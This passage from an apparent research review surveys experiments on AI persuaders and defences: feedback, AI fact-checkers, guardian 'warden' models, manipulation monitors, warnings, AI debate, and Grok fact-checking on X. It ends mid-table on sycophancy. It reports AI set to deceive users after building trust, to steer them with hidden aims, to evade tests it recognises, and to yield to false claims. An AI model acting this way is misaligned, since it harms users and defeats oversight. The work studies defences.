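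So feedback protects people from an adviser that is often wrong, but it can make them more vulnerable to a hostile one that waits before misleading them. That adviser answers the early questions just as an honest expert would, so people can't tell the two apart by a perfect record. The annuity chatbot could answer the man's questions about tax and life expectancy accurately, because he might look those answers up, and mislead him only about the contract.

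### Hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, some participants got a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant", with an answer but no reasons. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but with feedback people still followed reliable hints more often than unreliable ones. They seem to judge an adviser partly by whether its earlier answers were right. Without feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded 16 percent of people with a hint and 48 percent with a conversation, so its explanations made its wrong answers more convincing.

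The human advisers in the fourth experiment were other participants with no special knowledge, who argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. They were less persuasive than GPT-5, and giving four right answers in a row made them only slightly more persuasive. One reason may be that they often defended right answers with false claims, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI.

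These conversations were between strangers, as were the contests with human persuaders, so they provide little evidence about advice from the man's daughter, whose track record goes back decades.

### When the truth has an advantage

These experiments also tested the truth advantage. Across all the first and last conversations that allowed a fair comparison, the AI persuaded 81 percent of people who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 71 percent when its answer was false.

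The estimated advantage grew with people's confidence in their answer, from about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50 percent sure to about 17 for someone who was 90 percent sure. Nearly all of this increase came from people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the AI's predicted success against them fell from 82 to 60 percent. Someone who is sure and correct often knows a fact that contradicts the false argument, while someone who is unsure has little to check it against. This may be why GPT-4o had no clear truth advantage in the conspiracy experiments when it could lie, since the researchers had chosen people who were unsure.

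Some of the truth advantage came from the AI conceding. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, it conceded in 54 percent of conversations. Without all the conversations that included concessions, the overall truth advantage was slightly too small to distinguish from zero, but the link with confidence remained. A hostile persuader could choose claims that are easier to defend.

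Human advisers had a larger advantage when telling the truth. In their final conversations they succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones, and they did worst when arguing for a false answer they had rejected themselves. Perhaps people find it hard to argue well for something they don't believe. If so, listeners have some protection against human liars that they lack against AI.

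Confidence is also a poor safeguard. Participants got 45 percent of answers wrong even when they were at least 90 percent confident. The questions were chosen to be tricky, so the figure would probably be lower for everyday knowledge. But people often ask for advice because they are unsure, as the man was about annuities, and when participants were unsure, the truth had almost no advantage.

### Fact-checkers that make mistakes

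An AI fact-checker is a simple kind of guardian assistant, and an early one worked badly. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, recruited 2,159 Americans and gave them 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw what ChatGPT 3.5 had written about each headline, and others saw fact-checks written by people. The researchers measured discernment as a difference:

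discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. Compulsory AI fact-checks lowered it by 4.5, which was not distinguishable from zero.

ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but only three of the 20 true ones. It labeled four true headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other 13. Belief in the four mislabeled headlines fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the false headlines that received uncertain answers rose by 9.12 points, though there were only two of these. The uncertain answers may have made them seem more plausible.

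More recent models make better fact-checkers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with web search. The chatbots' verdicts were correct 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. The older ChatGPT 3.5 judged 52 percent of headlines correctly, counting "unsure" as wrong, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does.

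But people still followed the chatbots' wrong verdicts. Trust in a true headline rose by about 1 point on a five-point scale when a chatbot called it true, and fell by about as much when a chatbot called it false. Trust in a false headline rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points when a chatbot called it true. The chatbots cited their sources and showed their searches, so making evidence available was not enough to protect people from the chatbots' mistakes.

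Every group in this experiment had a chatbot, so some of the change might have happened without one. The chatbots also had an advantage that a guardian often wouldn't, because they were instructed to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and many of the headlines came from such sites.

### Corrections that people don't want to hear

People can also reject a correct fact-check. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, told Americans that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An AI fact-checker then said that gun ownership had not changed. In the first study, of 302 people, those who were more liberal and favored gun control were more likely to keep believing the claim.

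On average, these participants expected an AI fact-checker to be right about 70 percent of the time, but individual guesses ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In the second study, the researchers told 1,072 people that the checker was either 67 or 97 percent accurate. The higher figure lowered belief in the claim by about half a point on a seven-point scale and weakened the link between people's politics and their belief by about a third.

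Giving weight to prior beliefs is partly reasonable. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure of a claim, and a checker that is equally accurate on true and false claims calls it false. If the checker is right 67 percent of the time, the person should still be about 66 percent sure. If it is right 97 percent of the time, they should be only about 11 percent sure:

0.8 × 0.33 ÷ (0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.67) ≈ 0.66

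0.8 × 0.03 ÷ (0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.97) ≈ 0.11

The participants seem to have responded to the stated accuracy much less than this calculation suggests they should. They may not have believed the 97 percent figure, which the researchers had made up.

The study used only one claim, which suited one side of the debate, and its data come from 2023, when people knew less about language models. Every participant saw a correction, so the study can't show how much the corrections helped. It does suggest that a guardian would have the most trouble when its user wanted the misleading message to be true. The man may dislike hearing that his guaranteed income has a catch, and an accuracy figure on the assistant's website might not persuade him.

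### Feedback that could keep trust accurate

The feedback that worked for the students was immediate, certain and about the adviser they were using. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a similar approach with 450 people solving reasoning puzzles, who could consult a chatbot secretly set to answer some of them wrongly. One group earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this combination raised the share of its wrong answers that they rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more discerning.

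Even so, they followed most of the wrong advice. In the group with pay and feedback, people solved 45.5 percent of the puzzles when the available chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent when they had no chatbot. The study did not test pay and feedback separately. Pay alone may not be enough, since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

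In everyday life, people are seldom told whether the advice they got was right. The man might not learn about the withdrawal charge until he needs his money years later. If he heeds a guardian's warning and doesn't sign, he may never find out whether the annuity would have suited him. He is more likely to learn from the warnings he ignores, but if nothing goes wrong soon after, he may mistake a correct warning for a false alarm.

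One substitute is to test the assistant on conversations already known to be honest or misleading. Every so often, the user could see how it judged a few of each, alongside the right answers. An outside organization should choose the cases and keep the score, because a dishonest assistant could invent a good record. The cases also have to resemble real ones closely enough that the assistant can't recognize a test. Otherwise, a hostile assistant could pass every test and deceive the user afterwards.

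Published accuracy figures would need the same independence. They would also be more useful if they were broken down by type of decision, because an assistant that is 97 percent accurate on news headlines may be much worse at judging financial contracts. It would also help to report false alarms separately from missed deceptions.

A second source can provide feedback before anyone knows the outcome. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used both AI and manual tools to check articles based on data. Their trust rose when the two agreed and quickly fell when the numbers differed, even if both supported the same conclusion. The study was too small to show whether this made people more accurate. Also, two assistants built on the same model might agree because they make the same mistake. For the annuity, the contract is the better second source. A guardian could show the man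 the withdrawal clause, so he could check the warning without trusting either AI.

*Beyond AI advice* reports that people and AI are more accurate together when they judge independently and someone then combines their answers. A guardian could therefore ask the man what he thinks of the offer before giving its own view. He would then have his own judgment to compare with the warning and, over time, a record of which of them had been right.

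## Trials in which a persuader and a defender reach the same person

Asking the man first what he thinks of the annuity is sensible, but a guardian assistant also has to help him while the chatbot is still trying to sell it to him. Between May and October 2026, five research teams reported trials that exposed the same person to both a persuader and some form of defence.

*LLM Wardens* describes a trial in which a second AI read the conversation and privately advised the user. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested an animated dog that sat beside the chat and barked when it detected manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a trial of an interface that highlights manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies and explains the chatbot's possible aim. The other two teams showed people a notice before the conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026),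 in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people about AI in general, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, revealed the chatbot's actual instructions.

| Trial | People | Defence | Outcome | Without it | With it | Honest AI included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Wardens* | 120 | Private advice from a second AI | Chose what the hostile AI wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% | Yes |
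| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 150, in five groups | Warnings during the chat | Followed the AI's steered suggestions | 71.7% | 53.7% | No |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | 488 | Labels on manipulative replies | Shift towards a harmful belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | No |
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | Short warning beforehand | Change in political views | – | 48% smaller | No |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 | Disclosure of the AI's instructions | Change in political views | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | No |

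Every defence reduced the persuader's effect, by between a quarter and about three quarters. The outcomes differ too much to rank the defences. Whether a trial included an honest AI (last column) matters more, because without one we can't tell whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious of anything an AI told them.

### Private advice during a decision

Each participant in the warden trial made four decisions: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant, which plan to pitch to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. They discussed each decision with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In two randomly chosen conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as steering the participant into a worse fund with a high broker fee. In the other two, it gave honest help. Some participants also had a "warden", the older and weaker Gemini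 2.5 Flash. After each message from Gemini 3 Flash, the warden either sent the participant a short private note or stayed silent.

Without the warden, people chose the option the hostile AI was steering them toward 65.4 percent of the time. That figure overstates how many people the AI manipulated, because some would have chosen the same option anyway. No group made the decisions without an AI, so the trial can't show how many. The 35-point difference between the groups with and without the warden is more informative.

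The warden helped most with the investment, where it cut the hostile AI's success by 45 points. In one conversation, the warden noted that the hostile AI kept pushing the Harbor fund although the participant had correctly worked out that another fund had the higher expected value, and it advised sticking with that calculation. This is encouraging for the man with the savings, but he has not heard of the withdrawal charge, whereas the participant had read the odds for each fund before the chat.

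The warden helped least in the hiring scenario, where the 19-point reduction could be due to chance. An AI that favors the weaker candidate talks mostly about strengths and weaknesses, as an honest AI would. The hostile AI was easier to spot when it asked for access to someone's entire home directory or told a colleague that choosing the safer plan would hurt the team's reputation.

### The price of false alarms

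The warden also gave warnings in honest conversations, where it lowered the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. When an honest AI raised doubts about the candidate a participant preferred, the warden described this as an attempt to overturn the participant's decision. In the investment scenario, it flagged an honest AI's emphasis on expected returns as possible steering, and some participants who were already worried about the worst case became more cautious.

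Some of these warnings did no harm. When the warden objected to an honest coding assistant's request to read a project folder, people usually offered to upload the specific file or paste in the text instead. In the board scenario, people with a warden chose the better plan more often, even though the AI they were talking to was honest. The 8.6-point figure therefore probably overstates the damage, although it doesn't account for how annoying the warnings were.

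Whether the warden is worth having depends on how many conversations are hostile. In every 100 hostile conversations it prevented 35 bad decisions, and in every 100 honest ones it spoiled 8.6 good decisions. If both mistakes cost the user the same, it breaks even when the hostile share is:

break-even share = 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 20%

Below that share, the user would be better off without it. But falling for manipulation is usually worse than missing a good offer. If it is ten times worse, the threshold drops a long way:

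break-even share = 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 10 × 35.0) ≈ 2.4%

If 1 percent of someone's conversations are hostile, manipulation would have to be about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. Manipulation into buying a bad annuity might well be that bad, because it would tie up the man's savings for seven years. If a false alarm puts him off a good annuity, he can buy it next month. Manipulation by a chatbot that recommends restaurants would not be that bad.

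These thresholds are rough. *LLM Wardens* gives no margin of error for the 8.6 points, but if half the participants had a warden, there were about 120 honest conversations in each group, and the margin would be roughly 10 points either way. The true drop could be close to zero, or large enough to raise the first threshold to about 35 percent. The researchers also ran simulations in which language models played the users. In those, the warden cut hostile agents' success by 22.3 points and honest agents' success by 14.8, which puts the threshold at 40 percent.

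A user could improve the odds by switching the guardian on only for contracts, payments and requests for access. Hostile conversations are probably more common in those situations, and each one can do more damage. The guardian would stay off during everyday chats.

### Resisting without noticing

In the trial of the animated dog, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained a scripted manipulation, such as flattery or an invented personal memory. Whenever the dog detected manipulation, one group saw a warning they could dismiss. That group followed 53.7 percent of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7 percent in the group without the dog. The chatbot also described one of two real hotels much more warmly, although that hotel had worse ratings and cost more. Thirteen percent of the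 people with warnings chose it, compared with 50 percent of those without.

Participants could flag a suspicious message by clicking an icon, but 80 percent never did, and the warnings had no detectable effect on flagging. People who got the warnings also didn't report more manipulation afterwards than those who didn't. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that people can resist manipulation without recognizing it, but flagging took effort and had no effect on the task, so people who never flagged a message may just as easily have noticed the manipulation and not bothered to click.

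The fall in compliance is also hard to interpret. For eight of the ten manipulations, the researchers recorded whether people accepted or declined a suggestion, but some of the suggestions may have been good, even if they came with a compliment. Someone who had become wary of everything the chatbot proposed would have scored well on this measure. The hotel choice is better evidence, because one option really was worse.

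Two other groups read a briefing about manipulation before the chat, and a third had to write a reply to each warning before continuing. These groups followed between 59 and 63 percent of the suggestions. The researchers could not distinguish these rates from those with no defence or with dismissable warnings. The trial gives no sign that making people write replies helps, though with only 30 people per group, it doesn't show that doing so is counterproductive.

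The dog's detector, an openly available model called Llama 3.3 70B, caught about 8.7 of the ten manipulations per person and wrongly flagged about 4.1 other messages, so around a third of its warnings were false. If only 1 percent of messages had been manipulative, 96 percent of the warnings would have been false at the same error rates.

The detector's job was also fairly easy, because its instructions described the manipulations in nearly the same terms as the script that produced them. For the hotels, the script specified two or three warm sentences about one and a single plain sentence about the other, and the detector's instructions were to look for that kind of imbalance.

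Detection was much harder in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which used a deliberately subtle chatbot. Participants asked it for advice on everyday topics such as managing money, and it tried to steer them towards a harmful belief. Two of the study's researchers labeled 100 of its replies by hand and agreed only moderately about which tactics it was using (0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

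The researchers therefore gave up on an independent detector. Instead, they had the chatbot choose its tactic and hidden incentive before writing each reply, and the interface showed both to participants. No real persuader would disclose its plan, so the reduction from 15.3 points to 3.3 is evidence of what accurate labels could do if someone found a way to produce them.

Even with such labels, people rarely confronted the chatbot. They offered no resistance in 40.5 percent of their messages and challenged its motives in 4.6 percent. They rated it as much less ethical and reliable than the control group did, but their intention to act on its advice fell by less. A guardian may therefore need to suggest what to do next as well as point out the tactic. The man might respond better to a question he can paste into the chat than to the label "social pressure".

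### Would a warning also weaken honest corrections?

Even a warning of a few sentences nearly halved an AI's effect on people's views. In Orchinik and Rand's two experiments, people talked with either GPT-4.1 about housing policy or Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. The AI argued against each person's own view, but a computer picked the side for people near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in their views by 48.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Also telling them which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

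The reduction is small, about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale (0.7 to 3.4). But the 48 percent may understate the protection. There was no control conversation, so part of the change in both groups was probably ordinary drift, which no warning about AI would prevent.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had British adults discuss a policy with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Since August 2026, European Union rules have required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and one group saw a prominent label of this kind. The label didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, probably because nearly everyone already knew that they were talking to an AI. Views moved by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal, and their views moved by only 6.3 points.

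A fraudster would not publish the real instructions, but a guardian could show people the general warning before any conversation, without the persuader's cooperation.

Both results make disclosure look more useful than the American election experiment did. Everyone in that experiment knew the AI's aim, so it couldn't measure how much further uninformed voters would have moved.

A warning that weakened every AI equally would also weaken corrections of false beliefs. Orchinik and Rand did not test this and say it needs investigating. In the closest experiment, Costello and colleagues told some conspiracy believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and the correction still worked. In the final version of that study, 132 people received this notice and 333 had the standard dialogue, so a drop in the AI's effect as large as the one in the political experiments would probably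 have shown up.

That is somewhat reassuring, but the notice said only that the AI would try to persuade. The political warning added that the AI might manipulate or select its evidence, which a committed believer could easily use as a reason to dismiss whatever came next. The subject may also matter, because most policies have good arguments on both sides, so it is reasonable to discount an AI that presents only one side. There is less reason to discount an AI that argues only against a conspiracy theory that is simply false.

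The evidence on trust is mixed too. Orchinik and Rand's warning had no significant effect on trust in generative AI (down 0.8 points, interval −2.4 to 0.7). In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a 500-person experiment on health information, explaining the risks of language models lowered trust in the models but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people who role-played the training of a language model became harder for an AI to persuade. The paper calls for future training to help people tell malicious persuasion from helpful persuasion, because resistance alone would block both.

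One trial could answer most of this by showing half the participants the warning, then randomly assigning everyone to an AI that argues for a true claim or one that argues for a false claim. If the warning halved the persuasive effect of both AIs, it would have made people harder to persuade but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

The same trial should include a guardian assistant, to test whether it protects people better than a fixed notice. The warden cut the hostile AI's success by slightly more than half, but a few sentences of general warning achieved nearly as large a percentage reduction in a different setting. Nobody has compared the warden with a warning in human users. In the simulations, hostile agents succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could send only a standard notice of risk. But the simulated users followed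 the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the advantage might be smaller with real users.

### Hearing two AIs argue

None of these persuaders replied to the defender. Debate experiments come closer to a real contest. Researchers originally proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides which is right. The researchers hoped that a false argument would be harder to sustain when an opponent could expose its flaws.

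Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, citing sources, and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a session with a single copy.

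The average for the lone adviser combines two very different situations, which the researchers' detailed counts make it possible to separate:

| What participants heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers arguing for opposite answers | 63% | 70% |

People were right far more often when an opponent argued against a misleading adviser than when they heard that adviser alone. But when the adviser was truthful, they did 14 points better without an opponent. By these figures, a lone adviser is the better choice if it is right more than about 70 percent of the time. A guardian should therefore contradict a chatbot only when it has a reason to disagree. One that contradicted every chatbot would do harm in ordinary use, much as the warden's false alarms did.

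The debates also helped participants with mainstream views more than sceptics. Compared with a lone adviser, debates improved accuracy by 15.2 points for participants with mainstream views and by 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 507 people across several experiments. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with a debate but changed little with a single adviser (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after).

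The improvement is real but limited, because guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Among participants who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate, 74 percent were right. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Discussing the question in a group beforehand didn't raise it further. The man could ask his daughter and his friend from the bank to read the exchange separately, then compare their verdicts.

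AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after the debates, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent after hearing a single adviser. This matters because a guardian assistant has to read everything the persuader writes, and the persuader may convince it too.

Weak guardians looked more promising in the warden simulations. Hostile agents succeeded 34.7 percent of the time with no warden, 13.5 percent with a warden no more capable than the user it protected, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the hostile agent. Weak guardians may have done better here because noticing that someone is applying pressure probably takes less ability than working out which of two unfamiliar scientific claims is true. A weak guardian might therefore cope with a pushy sales chatbot but still be fooled about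 a medical treatment.

### From these persuaders to a capable hostile one

The persuaders in these trials were commercial models with a page or less of instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, but none of the trials with a defender used a model trained this way. Some researchers also limited their persuaders. The hostile AI in the warden trial had instructions to write only two to four sentences at a time. The chatbot in the trial of labels backed off when people resisted, and the one in the trial of the dog followed a fixed schedule however people responded.

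The persuaders also had less than an hour with each person, which left little time to earn trust and then abuse it. Over several months, a guardian would learn more too, about both its user and the other AI. No trial has lasted long enough to show which side benefits more from the extra time.

The defender also had an unusually good position. The persuader didn't know it was there and could reach the person only through a chat that the defender could read in full. Nobody attacked the defender. The AIs in the debates did answer each other, but the same model argued both sides, and Carro and colleagues limited each side to three turns of about 100 words. If two equally capable advocates raise human accuracy by 7 to 16 points, a moderate advantage for the dishonest one might cancel the gain. These experiments don't show how large that advantage would have to be.

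The trials also provide little evidence about paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. The warden's instructions listed warning signs such as false urgency, guilt, growing pressure and suspicious claims. The persuader in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* relied mostly on accurate claims. A trial that paired it with a guardian would be a much better guide to the annuity case than another trial with a persuader that uses flattery.

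Most of these conversations had nothing of value at stake, because the hotel bookings and board meetings were imaginary. People might pay more attention to a guardian's warnings if real money were at risk. The participants in the warden trial were 30 years old on average, and the oldest was 68, the same age as the man.

The defender could also become a danger. The dog's warnings changed people's decisions without making them report more manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that whoever controlled such a monitor could use it to steer the people it was meant to protect. The monitor would also collect data showing which users were easiest to influence. They call for independent audits and for software that runs on the user's own device. Running it on the device would be safe only if small, weak guardians were good enough.

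The defenders were basic as well. The warden was a standard model with a short list of instructions, and its developers plan to train a dedicated version. Better persuaders or defenders could move the 30.4 percent figure in either direction.

A more demanding trial would let the persuader and the defender prepare for each other, as companies do when they hire people to test their computer security. It would also mix a few hostile conversations into many more honest ones over several weeks, using small sums of real money. Researchers would learn whether the protection survives a prepared opponent and whether users still read the warnings by the end.

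Some precautions work even when people don't recognize the persuader. People who uploaded one file instead of opening a whole folder were safer if the coding assistant was hostile and lost almost nothing if it was honest. Similarly, the man could read the withdrawal clause and wait a few days before signing. A guardian could recommend those two steps for every large decision that is hard to reverse, without judging whether the chatbot was honest. It would still have to persuade him to take them while the chatbot was urging him to sign.

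## How people use AI to check claims outside experiments

In the trials that paired a persuader with a defender, the researchers chose the defender and recruited the participants. Outside experiments, someone who doubts a claim has to decide to ask an AI about it. The best public records of people doing this come from X (formerly Twitter). Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post and ask whether it is true. Grok replies in public, usually within minutes.

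### Who asks, and about what

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests sent between February and September 2025 to Grok or to Perplexity, an AI search engine that also has a bot on X. The requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. So people already seem to choose a fact-checker partly by its perceived politics, and they might choose an AI to protect them from a hostile one the same way. Supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats, and both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often.

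Some people who ask an AI about a claim aren't looking for an answer. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. An AI classified 24 percent of them as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users seemed to be tagging Grok to mock whoever had written the post.

When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 percent of the questioned posts true. By Grok's judgment, then, people who doubt a post are about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false. X's other correction system, Community Notes, lets volunteers write notes on posts and shows a note publicly only if enough other volunteers rate it helpful. It does little to support accurate posts because X never displays notes that confirm a post, although volunteers had written 2,981 confirming notes on the questioned posts.

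A guardian assistant would probably get a similar mix of questions, so it would need to reassure its user about honest messages as well as warn about misleading ones. If it cast doubt on everything, it would be wrong about half the time.

People may not ask AI to check claims very often. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analyzed 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first 12 weeks on X. They found that 76.8 percent of users appeared only once, and they describe adoption as widespread but shallow. That percentage probably overstates how many people asked only once, because they collected only a sample of Grok's replies. Renault and colleagues' figures imply about 22 million interactions with the two bots over seven months, so someone who had asked Grok ten times could easily appear in the sample once.

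The median reply got 44 views and no likes, so most of Grok's fact-checks reach few people besides whoever asked.

### How accurate the answers are

In the first version of their study, Renault and colleagues compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. Wack and Warren report that in a newer version, which uses 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with the professionals 57.9 percent of the time and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

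In the newer figures, Grok agrees with a professional about as much as another professional would. But when professionals disagree this often, agreement with them is a poor measure of accuracy. Many of the disagreements may be over whether a post is false or only partly false. For example, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts they both checked, and they gave opposite ratings, one true and the other false, to only 13.6 percent.

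Breaking news is harder for AI to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers during the fighting in June 2025. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok still missed some manipulated material in the 2026 war, but at other times it was right and cited professional fact-checkers.

Those citations may be important. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a study in which leading models did poorly at choosing among fine-grained ratings of accuracy, even with web search. Good evidence selected in advance helped them more than better reasoning did.

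AI fact-checkers may depend partly on human ones, and may also be displacing them. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes on X would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Other changes at X could have contributed, and the projection could easily be wrong because it used only three months of earlier data.

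Users often can't check Grok's answers easily. Only 30 percent of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, while 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches. This is a problem because the experiments on trust showed that people tend to follow AI fact-checks even when they are wrong.

None of these studies surveyed the people who tag Grok, so it is unknown whether they change their minds. Renault and colleagues instead showed the bots' fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in a survey experiment. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Someone who tags Grok to win an argument may be less open to its answer than these participants were.

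### A public chatbot that most visitors leave

At debunkbot.com, people can leave the conspiracy chatbot whenever they like, and most seem to do so before finishing the conversation. In an interview with American University, Costello said that about 65,000 people had tried it, but that is not a count of finished conversations. Dollman's weekly chart covers the first 30,000 or so visitors, and its scale shrinks about tenfold when it leaves out people who didn't finish. This suggests that very roughly one visitor in ten completed the conversation.

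By contrast, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) report in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* that in a paid trial in the United States, India and Singapore, at least 98 percent of the people assigned to a fact-checking chatbot in each country exchanged a message with it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because sending one message is easier than finishing a conversation, but the gap is very large.

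Among visitors who wrote at least a sentence or so about their theory, an AI judged that 44 percent had not described a conspiracy theory, and two thirds of those continued to the conspiracy conversation anyway. By that count, about a third of the people who continued had no conspiracy theory to correct.

### How uptake limits the benefit

This is a problem of selection. If the people who most need a correction avoid it, a large effect in a trial can produce a very small one in the population:

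change in the group's average = effect on those who use the chatbot × share of the group who use it

As a hypothetical example, if a dialogue lowers belief by 16 points and 5 percent of believers agree to have one, average belief among all believers falls by 16 × 0.05, or 0.8 points. If only 1 percent agree, it falls by 0.16 points.

Even this assumes that believers who agree to talk to a chatbot respond as trial participants do. They might respond more if they already have doubts, or less if they came to win an argument with it.

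A weaker correction can do more good than a stronger one if it reaches more people. If a short note under a post lowered belief by 2 points among those who read it, and 60 percent of believers read it, the average across all believers would fall by 1.2 points. Notes seldom reach that many believers at present. Only 3.3 percent of the posts that people asked Grok about in early 2026 displayed a note.

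Researchers have suggested several ways to raise uptake. In *MIT study*, Rand told Walsh that someone could post invitations on Reddit or challenge believers to convince the AI that they are right. The challenge is promising because in one of the experiments on why the dialogue works, belief fell even when people set out to persuade the AI. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) mentions a proposal to offer the chatbot to people who search for terms related to conspiracy theories. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that teachers have already used DebunkBot in lessons on critical thinking. These lessons reach students who would not have looked for it. None of these reports gives an uptake figure.

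Low use of guardian assistants is mainly a problem for society, because each person who uses one gets the full benefit however few others do. But the man with the savings would have to install one before he started talking to the annuity chatbot, when he had no particular reason to want it.

### Assistants that people already use

The best reply to the selection problem is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to an AI assistant, so nobody has to recruit them. Costello told American University that checking an odd claim with ChatGPT could become a kind of "epistemic hygiene", like brushing one's teeth. In another made-up example, if 60 percent of believers did this and each check lowered belief by 4 points, the average would fall by 2.4 points, three times as much as in the dialogue example.

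That would solve the recruitment problem, but people would still have to raise the subject. Unlike the trial chatbots, an everyday assistant also isn't instructed to argue against a particular belief. It responds to the user's account and may simply agree with it.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Measured rates depend heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates at or near zero for three small and mid-sized models on short tests, including tests of whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts a correct answer when the user objects.

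Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used much longer conversations, of up to 25 turns. A second AI played a user who was sure of a false claim and made a new argument for it after every reply. The table shows on how many of 100 questions each model ended up asserting the false claim itself.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
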